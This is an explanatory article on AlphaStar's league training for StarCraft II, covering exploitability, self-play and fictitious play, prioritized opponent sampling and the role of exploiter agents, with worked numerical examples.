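# Exploiter agents and league training in AlphaStar

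## What makes a strategy exploitable, and why is playing against yourself not enough?

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to play Blizzard Entertainment's strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the highest of the seven leagues into which the game's public server sorts human players. Its neural networks first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing one another in a "league", a growing pool of agents and saved copies of agents. Three main agents trained to beat all the others, while nine exploiter agents trained to find and punish weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account. The reason for this arrangement comes from game theory. In some games, a program that only plays against itself can keep winning without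 ever becoming harder to beat.

### The game and its ratings

StarCraft II, in its usual competitive form, is a game between two players, each commanding one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with its own units and buildings. Both start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for more buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games are played in real time and last roughly ten minutes. Players see only what their own units see, so they have to send units to find out what the opponent is building, which is called scouting. Much of the strategy is about timing. A player can put everything into a few basic fighting units and attack in the opening minutes (a rush), or invest in workers and technology to field a far stronger army late in the game. Roughly, a rush beats a player who invests early, early defence beats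 a rush, and investing early beats early defence because the investor builds a larger economy while the opponent spends resources on defences.

Competitive games usually measure skill with a rating, and the best-known scheme is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player $i$ has a number $r_i$, and the model predicts from the difference between two numbers how often one player beats the other. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, write the prediction, up to the choice of scale, as

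$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Blizzard's version of this rating system is the Match Making Rating, or MMR. Under the approximation that Vinyals and colleagues used, a 568-point lead means winning about 84% of games. AlphaStar's final agents were rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked human players.

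A single number per player can only describe a game in which skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) points out that Elo scores, which are used in chess, Go and StarCraft II, rely on this assumption. Suppose three players beat each other in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a 75% win rate. If the matchmaker only pairs A with B and B with C, Elo rates A above B and B above C by equal amounts. It therefore predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, when C actually wins 75% of their games. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the true win rates do not fit on one scale, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings, so a player's rating in such a game depends partly on who played whom.

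### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Game theory has a measure that does not depend on the matchmaker. It starts from the two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Such a game can be described by a table of payoffs, with one row for each strategy of the first player and one column for each strategy of the second. Each row or column represents a pure strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a pure strategy is one of three moves. In StarCraft, it would be a plan covering every situation that could come up, so the table is far too large to write down, but the same definitions apply. A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities.

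A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that it determines the value of the game. The first player can guarantee at least this score on average, and the second can keep the first from averaging more. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options, the value is zero if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

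Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write $u(t,s)$ for the average score of an opponent who plays $t$ against $s$, and $v$ for the value. In a symmetric game the exploitability of $s$ is

$$\text{expl}(s) = \max_{t}\, u(t,s) - v .$$

This is the most that any opponent can score against $s$, minus the value of the game. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $s$ is an equilibrium strategy. The maximum needs checking only over pure strategies, since a mixed reply scores an average of what its ingredients score. For rock-paper-scissors that leaves three replies to try:

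| Strategy (rock / paper / scissors) | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper beats the rock that the player throws half the time, loses to the scissors thrown a fifth of the time and draws otherwise, so it earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round. No other reply earns more, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.3. The even mixture holds every reply to an average of exactly zero, but it also wins nothing on average from a player who always throws rock.

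### Self-play goes round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a loop that trains a new agent to beat the current one, replaces the current one with it, and repeats. Chess and Go programs became superhuman this way. A learner that already wins nearly every game against a fixed opponent gets almost no signal about what to improve, but in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner.

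But the loop relies on transitivity. If a single number $f$ captured each agent's strength, and results depended only on the difference $f(\text{new}) - f(\text{old})$, then beating the latest version would mean beating every earlier version too. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Suppose version 1 always plays rock. The best response is paper, so version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the one before it every round, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show steady progress, while exploitability stays at 1. Version 3 also loses every round to version 1, which version 2 always beat. Researchers call this forgetting. Learners that change gradually also cycle, but more smoothly. Starting from the 50/30/20 mixture, they gain by playing more paper, and once paper is common, they gain by playing more scissors.

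*AlphaStar*, DeepMind's 2019 announcement of the results, uses three Protoss units to show how StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle. Immortals are ground units that beat Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot upwards and beat the flying Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which cannot hit anything in the air. The cycle is never this simple in real games, because armies mix units and players scout. Among the saved agents of AlphaStar's league, across all three races, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter, counting only win rates of at least 70%. They found only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

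### Fictitious play

An old remedy is to respond to the whole history of play instead of only the most recent play. In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Brown (1949) looked for procedures that would solve a game step by step on a computer. This work led to fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951. In each round, each player works out how often the opponent has used each move so far, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it.

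In rock-paper-scissors the arithmetic is easy to follow. Let both players open with rock and settle ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Paper is the best response to one rock. With one rock and one paper on record paper is still best, because it beats the rock and draws with the paper, and in the end it lasts for three rounds. By then paper dominates the record and scissors takes over, for five rounds, followed by seven of rock and nine of paper. The play still goes round the circle, but each stretch has to outweigh a longer past, and so the totals even out:

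| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 33 | 0.07 |

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. At any point the two players' records give a lower and an upper bound on the game's value, and both bounds converge to it. The averages therefore get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria, but Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that when a game has many equilibria, the averages may never settle on one.

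For anyone who wants to train a program this way, the theorem has an important limit: its guarantee covers the average strategy but not the latest move. In the example above, the latest move is still a pure rock, paper or scissors, with an exploitability of 1. *Approximating the Solution*, a set of UCLA course notes on game theory, includes an exercise in which one player in a two-by-two game must always play the best response to the opponent's record. The opponent can predict every move and so collects twice the value of the game.

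The other limit is speed. In rock-paper-scissors, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds. In 1959, the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that no zero-sum game would be worse than that. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player, in which halving the exploitability takes eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed a family of slower games, including one with 76 moves per player in which each halving takes 256 times as many rounds. These results rule out a fast convergence guarantee for all zero-sum games, but the games are artificial and don't show how fast anything converges in StarCraft.

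Fictitious self-play (FSP) applies the idea to learning agents by keeping frozen copies of all past versions and training against a uniform mixture of them. Vinyals and colleagues compared it with plain self-play in a reduced setting, with one map, Protoss on both sides and no exploiters. As a proxy for forgetting, they used an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% for self-play, which means that at a typical moment some older version could beat the current one more often than not, and about 70% for FSP. Yet the self-play agent was stronger against a separate set of test opponents, with an Elo of 1,519 to FSP's 1,143. Under FSP, many games go to old opponents that the learner already beats nearly every time, so AlphaStar's league selects harder opponents more often, which its designers call prioritized fictitious self-play.

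### Winning on average, beating everyone known, and being hard to exploit

That split result shows that "getting better" can mean several things. An agent can win a high share of its games on average, beat every opponent it has faced so far, or have low exploitability, which depends on all possible opponents, including those nobody has found. The invented win rates below show how these three measures can differ. The last two columns give each agent's win rate against its own best response and how far that rate falls below the 50% that an equilibrium strategy guarantees in a symmetric game.

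| Agent | vs. rush | vs. air units | vs. late army | Average | vs. best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 20 points |
| C | 55% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 0 |

Agent A has the best average but is the easiest to exploit, because anyone who learns that it struggles against late armies will win four games in five. Training that rewards only the average does little to correct this weakness, especially if few opponents use late armies. Agent B beats every opponent in the pool but is weak against a strategy that none of them uses. Agent C looks mediocre against all three opponents, but nobody can do better than break even against it.

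Real programs show the same pattern, though less neatly. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studied 43 programs, most of them from two programming contests, that play matches of 1,000 rounds and try to predict each other from the moves so far. One called Phasenbott won 232 points per match on average but lost 112 to its worst opponent in the pool. Shofar averaged only 152, but its worst loss was 17. A program can still do well on both measures. Greenberg had the highest average, 288, and lost fewer than 4 points per match to any opponent in the pool. Opponents from outside the pool can exploit these programs further. On average, a program lost 316 points per match to its worst opponent in the pool, and this rose to 420 when the researchers trained new opponents against each program individually.

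Human ladder results also measure average performance. AlphaStar played on the public server under anonymous accounts, against whichever opponents the matchmaker supplied, so nobody could study it over many games and come back with a plan to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. An agent like A could also reach Grandmaster rank.

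Even a match against a near-perfect opponent can hide a weakness, because equilibrium play is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the card game. The agent lost 0.72 chips a hand to a program close to equilibrium, but would lose about 2.4 to an exact best response. A player who picks actions at random would lose slightly less than that to its own exact best response.

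Leduc poker is small enough for a computer to work out the exact best response. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and hopeless for Go, with around $10^{170}$. An alternative is to freeze the agent under test. The agent is then part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train an opponent solely to beat it. The amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, though the bound may be loose if the opponent trained badly or too briefly. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues remark that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning line.

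## How does the league choose opponents for a main agent?

AlphaStar's three main agents, one per race, learn by reinforcement learning. Each plays a very large number of games, and an update rule makes the choices that led to wins more likely. The rule treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it does not by itself prevent cycles or forgetting. It only pushes the agent towards a best response to the mixture of opponents it faces. That mixture therefore determines which weaknesses training can correct.

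### Starting point, reward and frozen copies

A main agent begins as a copy of the supervised agent for its race. Vinyals and colleagues trained that supervised agent to imitate players in 971,000 human replays, then tuned it on 16,000 winning games from high-rated players. The three supervised agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players, and could already build every unit in the game.

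In the league, a main agent scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The score comes only at the end of the game, and a slow win counts as much as a quick one. This gives little guidance for thousands of actions, so the designers added two terms based on human play. The first gives the agent extra reward for following a strategy statistic $z$, a summary of the build order and units in a randomly chosen human game. Each type of extra reward is active with a probability of 25%. The second penalizes the agent when its action probabilities drift from those of the supervised agent. Both terms help the agent keep using a range of human strategies, whoever the opponent is.

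Every $2\times10^9$ steps (a step is one round of observing and acting), the system freezes a copy of the main agent and adds it to the league as a new player. This happens roughly every eleven hours at the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The main agent then continues training. The system sometimes resets exploiters to the supervised agent, but it never resets main agents, because they have to retain their counter-strategies to every player the league has produced so far. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, including the frozen exploiters.

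Some reimplementations make the timing of these copies depend on results. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale version built from the AlphaStar paper and DeepMind's released pseudocode. It saves a copy once an agent's win rate against past players exceeds 70%, or after a set number of steps. *Source code for ding.league.player*, from the open-source reinforcement-learning library DI-engine, has a similar rule that requires a minimum training time before any copy.

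### The recipe

A central program, the coordinator, assigns each main agent its opponents in fixed proportions:

| Share of games | Opponent | Method of choice |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | The latest version of a main agent, possibly itself | Self-play |
| 50% | Any past player in the league | PFSP |
| 15% | Past main agents it can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | PFSP, or self-play if there are no such players |

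Self-play here covers all three races, so the current Protoss agent also meets the current Terran and Zerg agents. The 50% share exposes the agent to strategies from the league's whole history, including those that only exploiters use. The last 15% guards against forgetting how to beat an old opponent and failing to counter a known exploit.

The paper gives few details of how that safeguard works, but DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player* shows one way to do it. With a threshold of 70% for a strong win rate, the code first checks whether the learner wins less than 30% of its games against any frozen main exploiter. If so, its next opponent is a frozen main exploiter. Otherwise, the code picks a main agent and looks for frozen copies of it that the learner beats less than 70% of the time. If there are none, the learner plays a current main agent.

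The second search can wrongly flag an agent's newest frozen copy, which is nearly as strong as the agent itself, so a win rate of 55% against it doesn't indicate forgetting. The DI-engine file contains a remedy, but its programmers have left it switched off. It lists the copies from oldest to newest and ignores the final stretch in which the win rate falls from each copy to the next. Win rates of 98%, 95%, 90%, 75% and 52% would then not be flagged, because they show ordinary progress. With win rates of 95%, 60%, 90%, 80% and 55%, the second copy would be flagged. The agent beats it less often than the copy that came after it, which suggests that the agent has forgotten how to beat it.

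### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Where FSP draws uniformly from all past players, prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) makes the chance of drawing an opponent depend on the learner's current results against it. For a learning agent $A$ and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of frozen players, Vinyals and colleagues give the probability of choosing player $B$ as

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

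The weighting function $f$ turns a win rate between 0 and 1 into a priority, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant $f$ would give FSP again. The default in AlphaStar is

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p ,$$

where $x$ is the agent's win rate against a player and $p$ is a positive number. The more often the agent loses to a player, the more often it has to face that player, and a larger $p$ makes this preference stronger.

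The win rates are estimates, and they go out of date as the agent learns. The agent plays almost no training games against an opponent it almost always beats, so those games alone would be slow to show that it had forgotten how to beat that opponent. In AlphaStar, separate evaluator machines play additional games to keep the coordinator's table of results current.

The paper does not give a value for $p$, but the reimplementations suggest that it was 2. In Liu and colleagues' mini-AlphaStar, which follows the released pseudocode, main agents sample past players with a weighting called "squared". DI-engine's main agents use a weighting with the same name, which *ding.league.algorithm* defines as $(1-x)^2$.

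An example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose a main agent beats each of 100 old players 95% of the time, and a new exploiter enters the league that it beats only 10% of the time. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter one game in 101. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=2$, each old player has a weight of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, or 0.25 for all of them together, while the exploiter alone has a weight of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The exploiter's share of the PFSP games is therefore

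$$\frac{0.81}{0.81+0.25} \approx 76\%.$$

As the agent learns to deal with the exploiter, that share shrinks. The table shows the exploiter's share under several weightings, assuming that the agent keeps beating the old players 95% of the time:

| Weighting | Agent beats exploiter 10% of the time | 50% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (FSP) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=\tfrac12$ | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
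| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=1$ | 15% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=2$ | 76% | 50% | 26% | 1% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=4$ | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 1% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 2% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

These are shares of the PFSP games, which make up half of the main agent's schedule. With $p=2$, the exploiter would start with about 38% of all games. If it were a main exploiter, the reserved 15% of games could raise its share to around half.

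The choice of $p$ involves a trade-off. At $p=\tfrac12$, the agent would rarely meet the one opponent that reliably beats it. At $p=4$, it would play almost nobody else, and could lose its skill against the other hundred before their weights rose enough to bring them back. $f_{\text{hard}}$ excludes only opponents the agent beats every time, although Vinyals and colleagues write that it gives no games to opponents the agent already beats. In the example, the old players together still get 24% of the PFSP games at the start, so the agent gets some practice against them.

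### From the average to the worst case

The same example shows why a uniform mixture can leave an exploit unanswered. The agent can raise its average win rate more by improving slightly against the old players than by learning to counter the exploiter. Its average over all 101 players is 94.2%. Learning to win half its games against the exploiter would raise that average by only 0.4 points, while winning one more game in a hundred against each of the old players would raise it by about one point.

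Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to "max–min" optimization, which looks for the agent whose worst result against any single player is as good as possible. FSP amounts to "max–average" optimization, which looks for the agent with the best average result against the league.

A short calculation makes the approximation precise. Let $x_i$ be the win rate against player $i$. If the sampling weights are $(1-x_i)^p$ and the updates follow the gradient of the win rate, then on average the agent's parameters move in the direction of

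$$\sum_i (1-x_i)^p\, \nabla x_i \;=\; -\frac{1}{p+1}\,\nabla \sum_i (1-x_i)^{p+1}.$$

Training reduces the sum of the agent's loss rates, each raised to the power $p+1$. If $p$ were 0, this would be the plain sum of the loss rates, and reducing it would raise the average win rate, as in FSP. As $p$ grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, until in the max–min limit only the opponent that beats the agent most often matters. With $p=2$, the agent reduces the sum of the cubes of its loss rates. In the example, the exploiter contributes 0.729 to that sum, and the hundred old players together contribute 0.0125.

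The minimum is only over players already in the league, so doing well on this objective does not guarantee low exploitability.

AlphaStar concentrates a main agent's training on the opponents that beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed nearly the reverse, a method that trains agents against opponents they beat or tie with, so that they "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". They wanted to widen the range of strategies in a population, whereas a main agent in AlphaStar has to play well on its own against everyone. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) reports that this method did poorly in two small poker games and, roughly speaking, did not make the population's behaviour more diverse. But the method was designed for symmetric games, and neither poker game is symmetric, so the test is weak evidence of how it would do in a game like StarCraft.

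### When the hardest opponent is too hard

If an agent loses every game to an opponent, it has no successes to build on, and $f_{\text{hard}}$ gives exactly such opponents the highest weight. PFSP therefore has a second weighting,

$$f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x),$$

which is zero at win rates of 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. It is also the variance of a game's result when a win counts 1 and a loss 0, so it favours games whose outcome is hardest to predict. Suppose an agent can choose among three past players that it beats 5%, 50% and 90% of the time. With $p=2$, $f_{\text{hard}}$ gives them 78%, 21% and 1% of the games, whereas $f_{\text{var}}$ gives them 12%, 65% and 23%. Most games then go to the opponent at the agent's own level, and the easy one still gets more games than the nearly hopeless one.

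Vinyals and colleagues used $f_{\text{var}}$ to choose opponents for main exploiters and for struggling main agents. A main agent can struggle in self-play against a much stronger main agent of another race. In mini-AlphaStar, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the agent then plays a past version of that opponent, drawn with $f_{\text{var}}$. This lets the main agent work its way up through its opponent's earlier versions.

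Neither weighting would be a good replacement for the other. In the example with 100 old players, $f_{\text{var}}$ would give the new exploiter only 2% of the games, because the old players' combined weight would be much larger than the exploiter's, even though the agent beats them 95% of the time.

### Testing the ingredients separately

Vinyals and colleagues also tested PFSP, alone and mixed with self-play, in the reduced, Protoss-only experiment that compared self-play with FSP. They trained only main agents, for $10^{10}$ steps on the map Kairos Junction. They estimated each agent's Elo from 11,000 full games against a separate set of opponents, which consisted of 17 agents trained to follow chosen human strategies and 40 early, relatively weak Protoss players from the full league. The last column of the table gives the same proxy for forgetting as before.

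| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The main advantage of mixing self-play with PFSP is that the agent forgets less than with self-play alone, while staying as strong. Self-play alone beat PFSP alone by 246 Elo points, probably because its opponent always improves along with the learner. Giving half the games to PFSP raised the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points without lowering Elo. The mixture's 21-point Elo lead over pure self-play corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51% or 52% on the scale used.

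PFSP gained 130 Elo points over FSP, but the two hardly differed in forgetting. This experiment is not a strong test of $f_{\text{hard}}$, which should help most when a rare but strong counter-strategy enters the pool. The frozen opponents were all past versions of main agents, and there were probably few of them. A run would have produced only about five if the reduced version saved copies at the same interval as the full league. In a more detailed comparison of the same methods, Vinyals and colleagues found that PFSP also produced a stronger population than FSP and a less exploitable solution.

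The full league uses a mixture close to the tested one. When a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to play, the 15% reserved for them goes to self-play, so exactly half of its games are self-play. The paper does not compare 35%, 50% and 15% with other proportions, so they look more like sensible settings than optimal ones.

Other projects have chosen different values. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, trained a Zerg agent at Tencent with 25% self-play, 60% PFSP and 15% PFSP against forgotten main players. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a simple fighting game, uses 80% self-play and gives the rest to past versions of the same agent, weighted with $p=\tfrac12$. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training curricula, includes a comparison of self-play, FSP and PFSP in the game LaserTag that found no difference after about 65 million steps.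 But the test opponent acted at random, so the comparison could hardly show whether an agent had forgotten a clever strategy. The developers suggest that longer training might be needed to see a benefit.

All these schemes can only choose among opponents that already exist. If a main agent's past versions all favour ground armies, it won't learn to handle a skilled air attack from them, however they are weighted. According to DeepMind, such gaps can arise because some strategies take longer to learn, so they look weak early in training and the agent abandons them for ones that succeed sooner. The abandoned strategies then never enter the league in a strong form. Han and colleagues found that PFSP let their agent consistently surpass its past versions, but was not enough for it to discover robust or new strategies. In AlphaStar's league, the exploiters supply many of the missing opponents.

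## What do the two kinds of exploiter do?

An exploiter is an AlphaStar agent with the same kind of neural network as a main agent. It starts from the same supervised agent and learns by the same update rule. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the types of agent in the league differ in whom they play, when the system freezes a copy of them, and how likely it is to reset them to the supervised agent. They also seem to differ in their rewards. Vinyals and colleagues describe the extra reward for following a human strategy statistic $z$ only for main agents, and Han and colleagues take this to mean that exploiters trained without it. If so, exploiters had no incentive to master more than one winning strategy.

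Each race had one main exploiter, which trained to beat the main agents, and two league exploiters, which trained to beat the whole league.

### The rules for each kind

| | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | The current main agents; while its chance of winning is below 20%, half its games are against past versions of main agents, chosen with $f_{\text{var}}$ | All past players in the league, chosen by PFSP |
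| Win rate that triggers freezing | Over 70% against all three main agents | Over 70% against every player in the league |
| Timeout | $4\times10^9$ steps (about 22 hours) | $2\times10^9$ steps (about 11 hours) |
| After freezing | Always resets to the supervised agent | Resets with a probability of 25% |

A main exploiter starts far behind its targets. On the public server, the supervised Protoss agent was rated 3,607 and the final Protoss main agent 6,275. Under the approximation that Vinyals and colleagues used for Blizzard's ratings, the supervised agent would win less than one game in 500,000. The formula is unreliable for such a large gap, but an exploiter that starts late in league training will clearly lose nearly every game.

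The curriculum of past versions deals with this. At first, $f_{\text{var}}$ picks mostly early versions of the main agents, and it shifts to later ones as the exploiter improves. The other half of the exploiter's games are still against the current main agents. Once it wins at least 20% of those games, it plays only the current agents. Vinyals and colleagues describe this curriculum only in their Methods section. In the main text, they write that main exploiters play only the current main agents.

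The reimplementation in DI-engine works slightly differently. It picks one of the current main agents and checks the exploiter's win rate against it. If that rate is below a set minimum, the exploiter always plays a past version of that agent instead. An exploiter could therefore play the current Zerg agent in some matches while still playing past versions of the Terran agent in others.

An exploiter is frozen early only if it beats the main agents of all three races. A trick that works only against Zerg does not meet this condition, but it can still enter the league through the timeout, which freezes the exploiter whatever its results. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), a paper on training exploiters with less data, describes the main exploiter as joining the opponent pool once it has converged. In AlphaStar, however, the timeout also adds exploiters that never found a weakness. These do little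 harm, because PFSP rarely matches the main agents against players they beat easily.

League exploiters have no special curriculum. They use PFSP over the same pool that supplies half of the main agents' opponents, and in DI-engine they also use the same weighting. They play only frozen copies, never the current main agents, and the newest copy may be several hours old. According to Vinyals and colleagues, league exploiters are meant to find global blind spots, strategies that no player in the league can beat. For example, if every player neglected its defences against air attack, a league exploiter could win by building flying units.

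Beating every player more than 70% of the time probably becomes harder as the league grows, because the league contains many specialists and a single one that counters the exploiter's strategy is enough to block early freezing. Late in training, most copies of the exploiter may enter the league through the timeout.

Each time a copy of a league exploiter is frozen and added to the league, the exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset. Otherwise it continues from where it was, with the new copy as an additional opponent, so training rewards it for beating its own strategy. Han and colleagues calculated that it goes four periods between resets on average, or about two days. About one run in ten gets through eight freezings without a reset, which takes nearly four days if each period runs to the timeout.

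An exploiter's training games update only the exploiter, because each learning agent in the league has its own set of machines. Main agents play against an exploiter only after a frozen copy of it joins the league, so they don't learn to defend against an attack while the exploiter is developing it. The main agents that a main exploiter targets still change a little during this time, because they keep learning from their own games.

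### Why a specialist finds what a generalist misses

DeepMind compares exploiters to practice partners. Someone who wants to get better at StarCraft may team up with friends to train against particular strategies. The friends try to expose the flaws in that person's play so that the person becomes harder to beat, rather than trying to become able to beat everyone themselves. DeepMind concludes that "playing to win is insufficient" and that some agents in the league should have a different goal.

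The comparison fits, except that a friend wants to help. An exploiter plays to win, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the main agent improves. It still helps, because the main agent later has to play against it.

Dark Templars show why a narrow list of opponents matters. These Protoss fighters are invisible unless the opponent has a detector, a unit or building that can reveal them. A player who rushes to get them can win quickly against an opponent without detectors, but has spent a lot on a plan that a prepared opponent can stop. Suppose that the current main agents have become careless about detectors, while many older players in the league have not. The table gives invented win rates for an agent that can either play its usual all-round game or rush for Dark Templars:

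| Strategy | vs. current main agents | vs. past players | Average for a main agent | Average for a main exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round play | 50% | 85% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Dark Templar rush | 75% | 30% | 52.5% | 75% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the main agent splits its games evenly between the two groups and weights all past players equally. It would lose 15 points by switching to the rush, so training steers it away from that strategy. The main exploiter plays only the current main agents, so it would gain 25 points from the rush. Both agents could discover the weakness, but training rewards only the exploiter for specializing in it.

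In principle, a main agent could do better than either row by rushing only when its scouts see that the opponent has no detectors. But it would have to learn the rush first, and a new strategy usually works badly at first. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them clumsily and win less often, so it is very unlikely to get through the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well by ordinary trial and error.

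A newly reset exploiter has less of this problem because it has no strong strategy to give up. If everything else it tries loses 99% of its games, a clumsy Dark Templar rush that wins 3% is already an improvement. The exploiter also starts from the supervised agent, so it doesn't have to discover the rush from random actions.

A main exploiter may itself be easy to beat. Vinyals and colleagues write that exploiters may quickly find specialist strategies that are "not necessarily robust against exploitation". In the invented example, the rush loses 70% of its games against past players, but the main exploiter never plays most of those players. No agent in the league is trained specifically to beat exploiters either, since main exploiters only target main agents.

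An exploiter that loses to other opponents is no less useful as a test, because exploitability depends only on how well the best reply does against the strategy being tested. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper reveals the full exploitability of one who always throws rock, even though both are equally exploitable.

The league's results fit this description. Vinyals and colleagues compared results between all the league's Protoss players and found that recent main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. Nearly all of the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles involved exploiters, as one would expect, since exploiters are specialists that were not trained to defend themselves.

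### Why exploiters start again

Suppose a main exploiter has found the Dark Templar rush and the main agents have learned to build detectors. Without a reset, the exploiter would keep training a network that rushes for Dark Templars in nearly every game. The easiest improvements would probably be small changes to that plan, such as attacking half a minute earlier or hiding a building better. These can be worth finding, but the exploiter would have to get worse for a while before it could switch to something like an air attack, so it would be stuck in the same way as a main agent.

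After a reset, the exploiter again has the supervised agent's varied play. Its old rush no longer wins much against the current main agents, so training is less likely to lead back to it, and another weakness may be easier to find. Vinyals and colleagues say the resets are meant to promote diversity. Their records of Protoss agents' army compositions give this some support, since the exploiters moved rapidly through different mixtures of units and the main agents did not. But the opponents also changed over that time, and the paper does not include a league in which exploiters never reset, so it's hard to say how much of the variety came from the resets.

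After each reset, an exploiter has to catch up with main agents that never reset. AlphaStar's exploiters could do this. Han and colleagues point out that its league exploiters kept getting stronger throughout training, even though they reset every two days on average. They infer that an exploiter starting from the supervised agent could become competitive with the main agents within a single training period. This is slightly overstated for league exploiters, which usually continue for several periods, but main exploiters did have only one.

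That one period of $4\times10^9$ steps corresponds to decades of game time, since AlphaStar's agents waited an average of 0.37 seconds between observations. When Han and colleagues tried the same scheme on much less hardware, a period with as many steps took more than ten days, which left the league with too few players. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew as the main agent improved. Resetting an exploiter is useful only if there is enough computing power to make it a strong opponent again before the period ends. This requirement was one reason later projects redesigned the exploiters.

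The paper does not explain why league exploiters reset less often. A likely reason is that a strategy that beats hundreds of different players takes longer to develop than one that beats three, and eleven hours after a reset would rarely be enough.

### The life of one exploit

For example, suppose a Protoss main exploiter has just been reset and loses nearly all its games. Half of its games are against past versions of the main agents, and some of the early versions build detectors late. In a few games the exploiter happens to open with Dark Templars, as some human players do, and wins. The update rule makes that opening more likely. The exploiter gets better at it and beats later and later versions, then starts to beat the current main agents, which also lack detectors. Once its win rate against them passes 20%, the curriculum ends. When it beats all three main agents in 75% of games, the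 coordinator freezes a copy, adds it to the league and resets the exploiter.

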